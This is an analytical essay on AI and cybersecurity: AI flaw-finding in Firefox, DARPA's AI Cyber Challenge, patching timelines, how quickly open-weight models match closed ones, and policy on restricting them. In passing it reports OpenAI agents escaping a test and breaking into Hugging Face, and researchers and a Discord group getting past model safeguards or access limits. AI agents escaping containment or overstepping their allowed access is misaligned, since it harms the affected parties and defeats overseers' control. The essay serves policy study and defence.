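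The dashboard gives a crude estimate for volunteer projects. Maintainers patched about 99 flaws a month between May and November, and 4,458 reports had no known patch at the end of that period. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take almost four more years, even if no new reports arrived. If half the reports turn out not to need a fix and the pace doubles, it would take about 11 months, or a year and a half counting from April. The time varies widely by project, from perhaps a few weeks for an active one to never for an abandoned one.

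Hospitals and utilities usually have to wait for a vendor to supply a fix. They then have to test it on equipment that patients or customers depend on, and may have to wait for planned maintenance before switching anything off. The 43-day median is therefore close to a minimum for installation. The upper end of the range allows for products that contain volunteer-written code, whose makers also have to wait for volunteers to repair it. This estimate is the least certain because the public figures don't separate hospitals and utilities from other organizations.

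Faster patching does not protect an old router or factory controller whose maker has stopped issuing updates. Its owner can disconnect it from the internet, put a protected system in front of it or replace it. Isolating a device may take days once someone knows it is there, but replacing all such devices will take many years.

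## Does defensive AI improve as fast as offensive AI?

Defenders could have tools as good as the attackers' for years and still fall behind if fixes reach users slowly. This equal capability is nearly automatic when both sides use the same model, but defenders also need equal deployment, meaning that they put their tools to work as quickly as attackers do. People who doubt the need for restrictions often treat the two as one claim when they argue that a new model helps defenders as much as it helps attackers, so each generation provides the defenses it makes necessary.

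### The case for defense

A model that gets better at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that flaw-finding AI is even more valuable for defense, because a patch permanently stops all attackers from using the flaw. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it only until someone fixes it.

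Defenders can also get the best model first, as the access programs of 2026 showed. Before Mythos, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, had already suggested giving powerful tools first to the people who maintain the most critical code (Withers 2025, *Tipping the Scales*).

Software companies hold their own source code and can scan it before release, when attackers can't yet reach the flaws. They can also use far more computing power inside their own networks than an intruder can. An intruder must either run a model on the victim's machines or send data to a server elsewhere, and both risk detection (Lohn, 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*). A defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, but an intruder doing the same might set off an alarm. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source code,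 which attackers can download and study on their own machines.

If flaws become easy to find, attackers could also lose the advantage of needing only one. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* describes this as a move from sparse to dense sampling. When searching takes scarce expert labor, attackers and defenders each examine a small part of the code and rarely find the same flaws, so a defender's search does little to stop an attacker. Once searching no longer depends on that labor, both sides find most of the flaws, and defenders can fix them. According to the post, defense should win in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches spread slowly.

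Mozilla thinks Firefox's flaws are finite, and wrote in April that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Schneier agreed, provided defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. This is much more true of browsers than of most other software. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan think defense will probably win eventually, especially in phones, browsers and major internet services. But they note that cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are also on networks, and think there may be "a few years of constant hacks" first.

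### Where attackers keep an advantage

Schneier is less optimistic about the short term in a post in *Entries Tagged "patching"*, where he writes that finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing it. An attacker can stop once an exploit works, but a defender has to fix the flaw without breaking anything else and then get everyone to install the fix.

Lohn, who works at the research center where Toner was director of strategy, collected nine common arguments that cyber conflict favors defense and nine that it favors offense, then asked how AI would affect each. The table shows four from each side.

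| Feature of cyber conflict | Side it favors | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders design their own networks | Defense | Small organizations could set up their systems as well as large companies do |
| Attackers must get past every layer | Defense | Attackers get more tries, but each try may expose them |
| Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Defense | AI defenders could share discoveries widely |
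| Attacks take time to prepare | Defense | Faster preparation would give defenders less warning |
| Attackers choose their targets | Offense | Better defenses would leave fewer easy targets, but more software would mean more targets |
| Defenders must keep systems running | Offense | AI could test updates and make them safer to install |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Offense | Faster progress helps attackers more, unless approvals speed up too |
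| Many programs share the same weaknesses | Offense | A few widely used coding models could repeat one mistake everywhere |

Lohn did not try to add these up, and he concluded that the field was "too multifaceted for a single answer". In September 2025, Withers tentatively predicted that AI would tend to favor defenders slightly, but he warned that this could reverse. Both wrote before Mythos, so their arguments about how organizations behave are probably less outdated than their estimates of what models can do.

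Lohn also gives an example of how a weaker attacker could beat a stronger defender. A defensive AI agent finds and deals with a million likely vulnerabilities and attack techniques, while an inferior offensive agent comes up with only a thousand. If just one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker has an opening.

Suppose the attacker's thousand ideas are a random sample of everything that could work. If the defender has dealt with 99% of the possibilities, about ten of the ideas will still work. At 99.9%, an average of one will work, and the chance that at least one does is 63%. The defender has to reach 99.99% to bring that chance just below 10%. These figures are pessimistic for defenders, because many attacks need several flaws in a row and failed attempts can give the attacker away.

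The calculation no longer applies if a stronger model finds everything a weaker one would, because a defender who fixed everything the stronger model found would then be safe from anyone using the weaker one. Withers calls this an important empirical question. Defenders probably shouldn't count on it, since GPT-5.5 found a serious flaw in Firefox after Mythos Preview's first big scan. But Mozilla had Mythos scan only selected parts of the code, so this wasn't a clean comparison of the two models.

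#### Adoption

Attackers can try a new model as soon as they get it, and they usually lose little if an attempt fails. A hospital or government agency may have to go through a long purchasing process before using it. It may also need approval before a tool can wipe an infected computer or shut down a program. Lohn suggests that buyers could approve a whole product line in advance, so that each new release is available immediately. That would save some organizations months, but someone would still have to decide how much the new model may do without human approval.

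Caution is often reasonable. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many other industries. Withers adds that attackers could turn defensive AI against its owner. If a system automatically cuts off machines that behave suspiciously, an attacker might trick it into locking out the people responding to the attack. Such a trick could do more damage as defenders give their AI more authority.

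Attackers face delays too. The most sophisticated operations have often taken months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, according to Withers, and Lohn points out that one slow step can hold up a whole campaign. AI is now shortening that preparation. By April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had confirmed that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Withers had considered a fully autonomous hacker speculative.

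#### Cost

Defenders may have bigger budgets, but they also have more to protect. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, according to Withers, but the newest models remain expensive and often do better the longer they run. Suppose a thorough scan with the best model costs $1,000 per program. A bank would pay $5 million to scan all 5,000 of its own programs, while an attacker who had the code could scan only the five that looked weakest for $5,000.

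The comparison favors defenders much more when many people use the same program. One scan of Firefox helps all of its users, so the cost per user is tiny. The owner of custom software has to pay the full cost, although Schneier points out that attackers generally can't get the code to study it.

Lower costs also expose organizations that used to be safe because skilled attackers had no time for them. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this protection "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees faced little risk of an expert break-in, even with poor defenses, because experts had more valuable targets. Irregular sells security services and so has a commercial interest in this warning, but the logic is sound. A small software company could suddenly need defenses that larger firms took years to build.

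#### Preparation

In the second footnote of her essay, Toner treats using a frontier model to defend against weaker ones as one useful part of preparing for attacks, not as a reason to stop models from spreading. A commenter on the essay agreed and added that "automation isn't automatic", so defenders who prepare in advance get more out of a better model.

Mozilla's experience supports the commenter. Its early experiments with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false alarms to be practical. In early 2026 it connected its new harness to the systems that Firefox engineers use to remove duplicate reports, track bugs and ship fixes. Mozilla says that switching to a new model was trivial once this was in place, so it was ready when it got access to Mythos Preview. A company that received the same model on the same day without such a system would have needed months to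 catch up. Mozilla also says that this kind of system is specific to each project, so other companies can't simply copy it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automated defense is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held from 2023 to 2025 for systems that repair planted flaws. Organizers modeled most of the flaws on real past ones. Each team's system had to work without human help. To prove that a flaw was real, the system had to produce an input that triggered it, such as one that crashed the program. It could also submit a patch, which had to remove the flaw and leave the program working.

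DARPA (2024) reported that teams in the semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge found 22 flaws and patched 15. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total at 59 flaws. The seven finalists did much better a year later, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
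| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

The last row rose, so repair improved faster than discovery in this contest. Systems in the final took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and teams spent about $152 per task. Writing a patch can therefore be fast and cheap, so most of D must come from other steps.

The percentages combine all teams' results, so they are an upper limit on what any single system achieved. The rules also changed between the two rounds. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that a system in the semifinal had to prove a flaw itself before getting credit for a patch. In the final, organizers checked each patch against the proofs from every team, which helped systems that were better at fixing flaws than at finding them. Each finalist also had $85,000 of cloud computing and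 $50,000 of credits for AI models. Some of the improvement probably came from these changes rather than from better AI.

Zhang and colleagues found that reliability explained most of the difference in scores. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 393 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working through all 143 hours. Testing one of the programs took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two other leading systems. Another system stopped for good when its main machine ran out of memory. Accuracy also affected the rankings. Only 32% of Theori's patches were correct, and the resulting penalty moved it from second place to third.

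#### What happened after the contest

All seven teams published their systems, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year after the final. Every system depended on the contest's cloud setup, which the organizers had shut down. Team Atlanta's needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Some teams had released versions or instructions for running their systems locally, but nobody could easily combine one team's best search tool with another's best patching tool.

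Chin and colleagues built a common platform, OSS-CRS, to solve these problems. They moved the winning system onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. On April 2, Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, had adopted the platform. That was almost eight months after the contest ended and five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The defenders' tools were free and had already worked in public, but a new generation of AI arrived before most defenders could use them.

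Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that one team's system, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects and that maintainers have so far patched 36 of them. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and nine of those had fixes. These shares, 58% and 36%, are lower than the contest's 80%, even though the systems can write patches. An automatic test decided whether a patch counted in the contest, whereas a maintainer of a real project has to find time to read the patch and agree that the problem matters.

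After the final, engineers reproduced 27 real bugs that the systems had found during the contest, but a few were outside what the projects considered a security risk. One project, for example, tells its users to expect errors when it reads a malformed document, so an input that causes one is not a vulnerability. Woeste suggests that future systems should read a project's documentation before they report anything.

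### Defenses that carry over to the next generation

Patching one bug does little to stop attackers from using the next model to find others. Defenses that block a whole class of attacks can keep working against later generations, and with enough of them, D will shrink.

Mozilla, for example, blocked one way out of Firefox's sandbox by changing the browser's design. The sandbox separates each website from a more powerful parent process, which controls the browser. Some of the parent's code is in JavaScript, a language in which objects take properties from shared templates called prototypes. Changing a prototype also changes the objects that rely on it, including those in trusted code. Security researchers had used this technique, called prototype pollution, to get from a website's process into the parent. Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes by default, so code could no longer change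 them.

This change was already in place when Mozilla set AI models to look for escapes, so the models' many attempts at prototype pollution failed. Defenders had finished blocking this class of attack before the new generation arrived, so D was effectively zero.

The change didn't block other routes into the parent process, and the models found several. Another of Firefox's broad defenses, RLBox, puts some code from outside developers in a sandbox and checks any data that comes out. An AI model found a gap in those checks. A barrier like this is software too, so it can have flaws, but it has much less code to inspect than the libraries behind it, and one repair to the barrier protects against flaws in many of them.

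#### Memory-safe languages

Programs in C and C++ can read or change parts of memory that they shouldn't, and attackers often use such mistakes to take control. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, prevent most of these errors. Of the 12 AI-found bugs that Mozilla described in detail, at least six were memory errors of this kind. In most of the six, Firefox kept using a piece of memory after releasing it.

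A change of language would not fix the other bugs. In one, a hijacked website process could send any image to the parent process, which would then try to decode it. The programmers had trusted the wrong source, a mistake they could have made in any language. Similarly, 12 of the 18 real flaws that DARPA credited to the AI Cyber Challenge finalists were in Java programs, even though Java is memory-safe.

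The main obstacle has been the cost of rewriting old code. AI could reduce that cost greatly, and DARPA is trying to automate translation from C to Rust through its TRACTOR program. Engineers have used AI to rewrite a large program, the JavaScript tool Bun, in Rust. But a rewrite can introduce new mistakes, and users still have to install it.

#### Formal verification

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. Engineers write a precise specification, such as "no user can read another user's files", then prove that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Lohn argues that even a superhuman attacker would have fewer ways in if more systems were provably secure.

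The proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so if the engineers forget to rule out some kind of attack, the program can still be vulnerable. Withers thinks AI could do much of the proving but warns that it is very hard to define what "secure" should mean for a complicated program. In 2025, he found that formal verification was mostly limited to fields where failure has severe consequences, such as aircraft electronics and cryptographic libraries.

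#### How much software do these defenses protect?

So far, they protect only a small part of it. Firefox shows how slowly old code is replaced. Mozilla sponsored Rust's early development and has used it in the browser for years, but memory errors still made up at least half of Mozilla's published sample in 2026.

Developers also release software with flaws they know how to prevent. In 2007, the nonprofit MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" types of vulnerability that were well known and easy to detect. Withers reports that most still appear on MITRE's current list of persistent weaknesses. Developers could have avoided these flaws without better AI, but many had too little reason to spend the money. Withers therefore recommends that governments demand more secure software when they buy it and hold companies more accountable for failures.

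Even modest lasting progress would matter if it accumulated. In the earlier example, D starts at six months and a new offense window opens every three. If D never shrank, there would never be a gap between restrictions. If lasting defenses made each generation's work 20% shorter than the last, the fifth generation would need only about two and a half months, and the first gap would come after a little over 14 months. With a 10% reduction, the first gap would come after almost two years.

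The real rate of saving is unknown, and new code can cancel it out. Lohn expects AI to leave defenders with more software to protect, some of it harder for people to understand. If most developers use the same few models, a flaw that one model tends to write could appear in thousands of programs. This concentration could also help, because an AI company that trained its model to avoid a type of flaw would improve all the new code the model writes. Someone would still have to replace the old code in cars, hospitals and power stations.

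## How soon do open models catch up, and what is a restriction worth until then?

A limit on one company's model protects people only until attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its first partners in April 2026, that took five to eight months, depending on which tests you trust.

This catch-up lag, L, can end in several ways. A spy agency might steal a model or train its own, or a criminal might get around the safeguards on a public one. The release of an equivalent open-weight model matters most, because it gives everyone the ability at once and can't be undone.

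### Forecasts and results

In the week of the Mythos announcement, AI researcher Nathan Lambert published *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in his newsletter Interconnects. He called it a blessing that open developers need 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a closed model can do. For cybersecurity, he only asked whether they were really keeping up with a lag of 6 to 9 months. The Stimson Center later cited that range as his estimate and expected a widely available open version of Mythos within a year. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class in 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

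The first serious candidate was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16 before publishing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading models. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41. Kimi K3 also attempted to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

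Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, succeeded three times in ten, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Kimi K3's one success matters more to an attacker than the averages, because an attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable model. With a 10% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and on a real one the early failures might expose the attacker.

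Another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced the next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14 but considered it dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while strengthening the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic thought GLM-5.3 had ended the defenders' head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) recalled the aim of preparing defenders before attackers had similar models and added, "But those models have now arrived." In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a free rival as dangerous, but not in suggesting that it nearly matches Mythos.

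Other assessments found a larger gap. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and got six to seven. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3's launch, but six to seven months before the launch, in January or February, the best public model was no stronger than Claude Opus 4.6.

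Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up with Claude Mythos 5 at attacking networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compared the two on three new simulated networks with stronger protections. These included real-time antivirus software and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank them, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

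Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model now matches Mythos Preview at attacking networks. The best evidence on writing exploits is GLM-5.3's 12% against 14%, which is close. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out a little under five months after April 7, and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out seven to eight months after that date.

These lags are fairly typical. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matched earlier open models with similar closed models and counted the months between their releases.

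| Tester | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 6 months, from the release dates |

Open models' lag shrank after 2025 and then, in AISI's view, stayed about the same. Anthropic's June forecast was too late for the first open model to catch up, because Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later. Lambert's forecast of 6 to 9 months implied a date between October and early January, which is about right for Kimi K3.1 Pro and slightly late for GLM-5.3.

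### Why the answer depends on the test

In July, SecureWorld's *Alert* ran a headline saying that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". That month, AISI found the model level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks. Like Kimi K3, it had produced no full exploits on ExploitBench. Both the headline and AISI's result could be true, because an attack takes much more than finding a bug.

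An experiment by the security company AISLE shows how small the gap can be. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave a range of other models snippets of code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. According to The Decoder, all eight models he tested on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system spotted it. But much of the work is finding the right few lines in a huge program, which Mythos Preview had to do before building an attack from them.

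GLM-5.3's launch caused similar confusion. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). CyberGym only tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, so a lead there is weak evidence that a model is better at breaking into defended systems.

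General benchmarks of reasoning or coding are an even weaker guide. Lambert argued in April that open models have been better at keeping pace on well-known benchmarks than at working reliably as agents in unfamiliar situations. A long attack requires that reliability. General benchmarks could also understate an open model's hacking ability, because a developer can train a model specifically for hacking, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Lambert was more optimistic about open models staying close in narrow fields involving code than in general ability.

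The harness that connects a model to its tools also matters. Aspen Digital reports that the security researcher Niels Provos used one to reproduce some of Mythos's findings with Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, which anyone could buy. Attackers with good harnesses may therefore catch up before any model does. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

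People who have a model's weights may also be unable to run it. In April, Lambert guessed that a model the size of Mythos might need about 100 high-end chips, at around $10,000 a day. He concluded that an open version would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". His guess was reasonable for Mythos but doesn't apply well to its imitators. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth of the number behind Lambert's estimate. Epoch AI's researchers paid only about $1,000 in computing for each of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Open models are also cheaper to run than older closed models of similar ability. AISI put the cost of a full run on its simulated network at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2.

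### How distillation affects the lag

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can shorten L because it gives the developer ready-made examples of good work and avoids some expensive trial and error. The Decoder suggested that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at exploits. The likely reason is that the stronger model's outputs contain few exploits to learn from if its safeguards block requests for them.

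If open-model developers catch up partly by training on a closed model's answers, gated access delays them as well as keeping attackers from using the model. An unrestricted release in April might then have led to the first open equivalent sooner.

The gain is probably modest, though. A developer can automatically test whether an exploit works, so a model can learn through practice without a stronger model to imitate. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practice in controlled environments. In April, Lambert also expected that developers could teach most of the necessary skills through coding, using public data. Ending distillation completely would probably lengthen L without preventing other developers from catching up.

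Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, treats distillation mainly as a political weapon. He calls Anthropic's public accusations that Chinese companies distilled its models "regulatory capture", an attempt to use government rules against competitors, because a ban on those companies' models would make Anthropic's business safer. Whatever Anthropic's motives, they don't affect how much distillation shortens L. Lambert also asks why a company with such dangerous technology cannot secure its own service, since a group on the chat platform Discord gained access to Mythos even during its most limited private test. That break-in is relevant here because L was close to zero for the group.

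### How much protection does five months buy?

In the model with D and L, a restriction can shorten an offense window by at most L. The table below assumes L is five months and uses rough estimates of defense time, D, for each group of defenders. The last column shows how much of the offense window the restriction removes.

| Group | Defense time (D) | Offense window that remains | Share avoided |
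|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed vendors with automatic updates | 2 to 6 months | 0 to 1 month | 83% to 100% |
| Hospitals and utilities | 12 to 36 months | 7 to 31 months | 14% to 42% |
| Volunteer open-source projects | 18 to 48 months | 13 to 43 months | 10% to 28% |

If L is eight months, the share for hospitals and utilities would be 22% to 67%. In either case, the restriction gives browser makers nearly all the time they need but leaves most other defenders exposed for a long time.

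These shares weight every month equally. If defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first, the early months matter more, and five months could remove well over 14% of the harm to a slow hospital. The estimate also assumes defenders use the time, but Anthropic's program had reached only about 200 organizations by summer.

### The pressure to restrict open models

Once an open model matches a closed one, restricting the closed model no longer keeps the ability from criminals, even if the restriction formally remains in force. By December 2026, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused no requests in AISI's tests, while Anthropic's public models still blocked similar work. Such restrictions still inconvenience people who would rather use a product from a company with rules.

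In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to investigate a break-in by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. It tried to use commercial models for the investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to Aspen Digital, it then turned to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai later presented GLM-5.3 as a way to give small security teams and open-source developers tools that a few closed-model companies would otherwise control.

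Once open models catch up, a government can let the old limit lapse or restrict the open models as well. Restricting them could turn a limit meant for a few months into a lasting one.

In mid-July, the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Lambert had heard that an order would probably cover only Chinese models and government use, but he feared that wider limits would follow. He thought the most likely outcome was a ban or indefinite delay for any open model well above the level of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Z.ai and Moonshot, which are Chinese companies and didn't need American permission, have since published models above that level.

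Leicht and Phillips-Robins write in Lawfare that an official review could be much harder for an open model to pass. Officials vetting a closed model can take its safeguards into account, but users of an open model can remove its safeguards later, so the bar for approval may be "prohibitively high". Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, without altering the model. CAISI says in its discussion of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

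This rules out the usual way of ending a restriction, which is to add safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 when it trusted the safeguards, and the government lifted its June export controls after the company added another safeguard. Developers of open-weight models can't meet that kind of condition, so a limit on those models could end only when defenses had matured, which may take hospitals years, or when officials gave up on the limit. Lambert expects the permitted level of ability to rise much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because the makers of closed models are better at lobbying.

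Congress has considered rules that could have the same effect without mentioning open models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow them down or shut them off. No developer can do that to copies on other people's computers. If the law applied to open-weight models, it would in practice ban the most powerful ones.

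Leicht and Phillips-Robins can easily imagine a ban like the one on Mythos covering open models that Americans develop, or even any open model that runs on American servers. They think national security agencies could persuade political leaders that a ban was the only choice, especially if nobody had prepared tests and standards. They recommend that CAISI start work now on evaluations for open models, on the assumption that the safeguards will fail.

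Lambert's main objection to a ban is that criminals could still get the models unless China banned them too, while American companies and researchers would lose them. He thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and governments are not close to one. A US ban might still stop some careless or unskilled criminals from renting the models on American cloud services. But it would do little against anyone able to download the weights and rent computers abroad.

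The pressure also depends on how much harm people see. In the fall, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible change. After the wave of critical flaws in October, he mostly stood by this but admitted he was nervous. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. The later events exposed a weakness in his original argument, since attackers may need more than a month to make use of a new model.

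### Nonproliferation, a short delay or resilience?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would try to keep dangerous abilities scarce by tracking advanced chips and locking down the weights of dangerous models. Their case is strongest where mistakes can't be undone. Officials who hold back a harmless model can release it later, but they can't recall a dangerous model's weights once they are public. Slow defenders also need a long lag (L). If a hospital takes two years to secure its systems, a policy that kept attackers two years behind would protect it for that whole time.

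The record so far makes that hard to believe. To cover the slowest hospitals in the table, L would have to be about seven times the five months GLM-5.3 took to appear. L didn't grow in 2026, even with US restrictions on chip exports already in place, but it might have been shorter without them.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that an attempt to stop AI's spread would also have to escalate. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while developers everywhere know the core techniques of AI. Governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then public access to capable closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. They add that governments built the nuclear regime once, whereas each new digital technology would call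 for new controls, so the result would look like "a permanent expansion of government powers". Their reasoning is close to the treadmill argument, though they oppose the restrictions.

Their historical examples are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. They cite the growth in FBI surveillance after terrorist attacks with dynamite as an example of new powers that Americans accepted. But the US government once put export controls on encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled those restrictions back. Restrictions on a technology can therefore end, though for encryption this took a long political and legal fight.

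A short delay can work with a much smaller L. Helen Toner's idea of adaptation buffers is that defenders should use the time before an ability spreads, and Anthropic's program for Mythos Preview put something similar into practice. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for companies such as Mozilla, which control their own software and could patch it quickly. The table supports their view, since even a five-month lag covers nearly all the time such companies need.

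Most defenders, however, are not like Mozilla. Also, nobody has tied the end of a restriction to the moment attackers catch up. If governments and developers did so, each restriction would last about five months, however slow hospitals were to prepare. If new offense windows then opened at random, once a year on average, the public would be free of restrictions about 66% of the time. If they opened every three months on average, the figure would be 19%. When open models catch up faster, defenders have less time to prepare, but the restrictions also end sooner.

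Anthropic has not followed this rule. It announced in September that comparable models had arrived, but it still has not opened Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to the public. It could fairly answer that open models have yet to match Mythos 5.2, but that is a reason to restrict Mythos 5.2, not abilities that anyone can now get by downloading an open model.

Developers of open models can also delay their releases. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 for two weeks, one of the few restrictions of 2026 with a definite length. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the "permanent approach" of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register. Two weeks is too short for most repairs. Holding the model for another three months would have lengthened L from about five months to about eight. But the United States can't order a Chinese company to wait, and a company that waits alone may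 lose customers to competitors.

Supporters of resilience would rather spend effort making systems harder to attack and quicker to recover. Their best argument is that this works no matter how the attacker got the model. A hospital that has separated its critical machines from the internet is safer whether the attacker uses a stolen model, a spy agency's private one or a free download. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that when worms spread across the early internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at patching, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Like Carlini and colleagues, they cite fuzzers, which defenders came to rely on.

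Aspen Digital makes the most concrete proposal. It wants the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to give operators of critical infrastructure a catalog of useful models and harnesses, with training and worked examples. The training is essential because many defenders have never searched for vulnerabilities and couldn't judge a model's findings. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, and a small utility couldn't use a list like that without help deciding what to fix.

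But resilience also takes time, and without any delay attackers would have all of D. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this. They say the early internet went through a painful period in which teenagers could bring down major websites, that restricting advanced models might help in the short run, and that reviews before release could give defenders more time. But they object to relying on restrictions after the few months are over.

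A delay can therefore be combined with a program of repairs, and without repairs it is worth little to schools and hospitals. The Stimson Center doubts that governments will do both, because restrictions use up money and attention that should go to defense. Another reason for doubt, from Kapoor and Narayanan, is that the president can restrict a few companies with one decision, while resilience needs funding from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government has not been good at. The administration that set up reviews of new models has also proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027.

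## What happens where defenses take years, as in biology and cryptography?

Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe Mythos as "in some ways, easy to deal with", because companies such as Mozilla could quickly patch their own software. They expect biology to be harder. AI companies want their models to speed up biological research, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins think will probably also help criminals and hostile states design weapons, just as training in software engineering made models good at hacking. Vaccines, stockpiles and sturdier infrastructure take a long time to build, and in their view perfect resilience to pathogens is nearly impossible.

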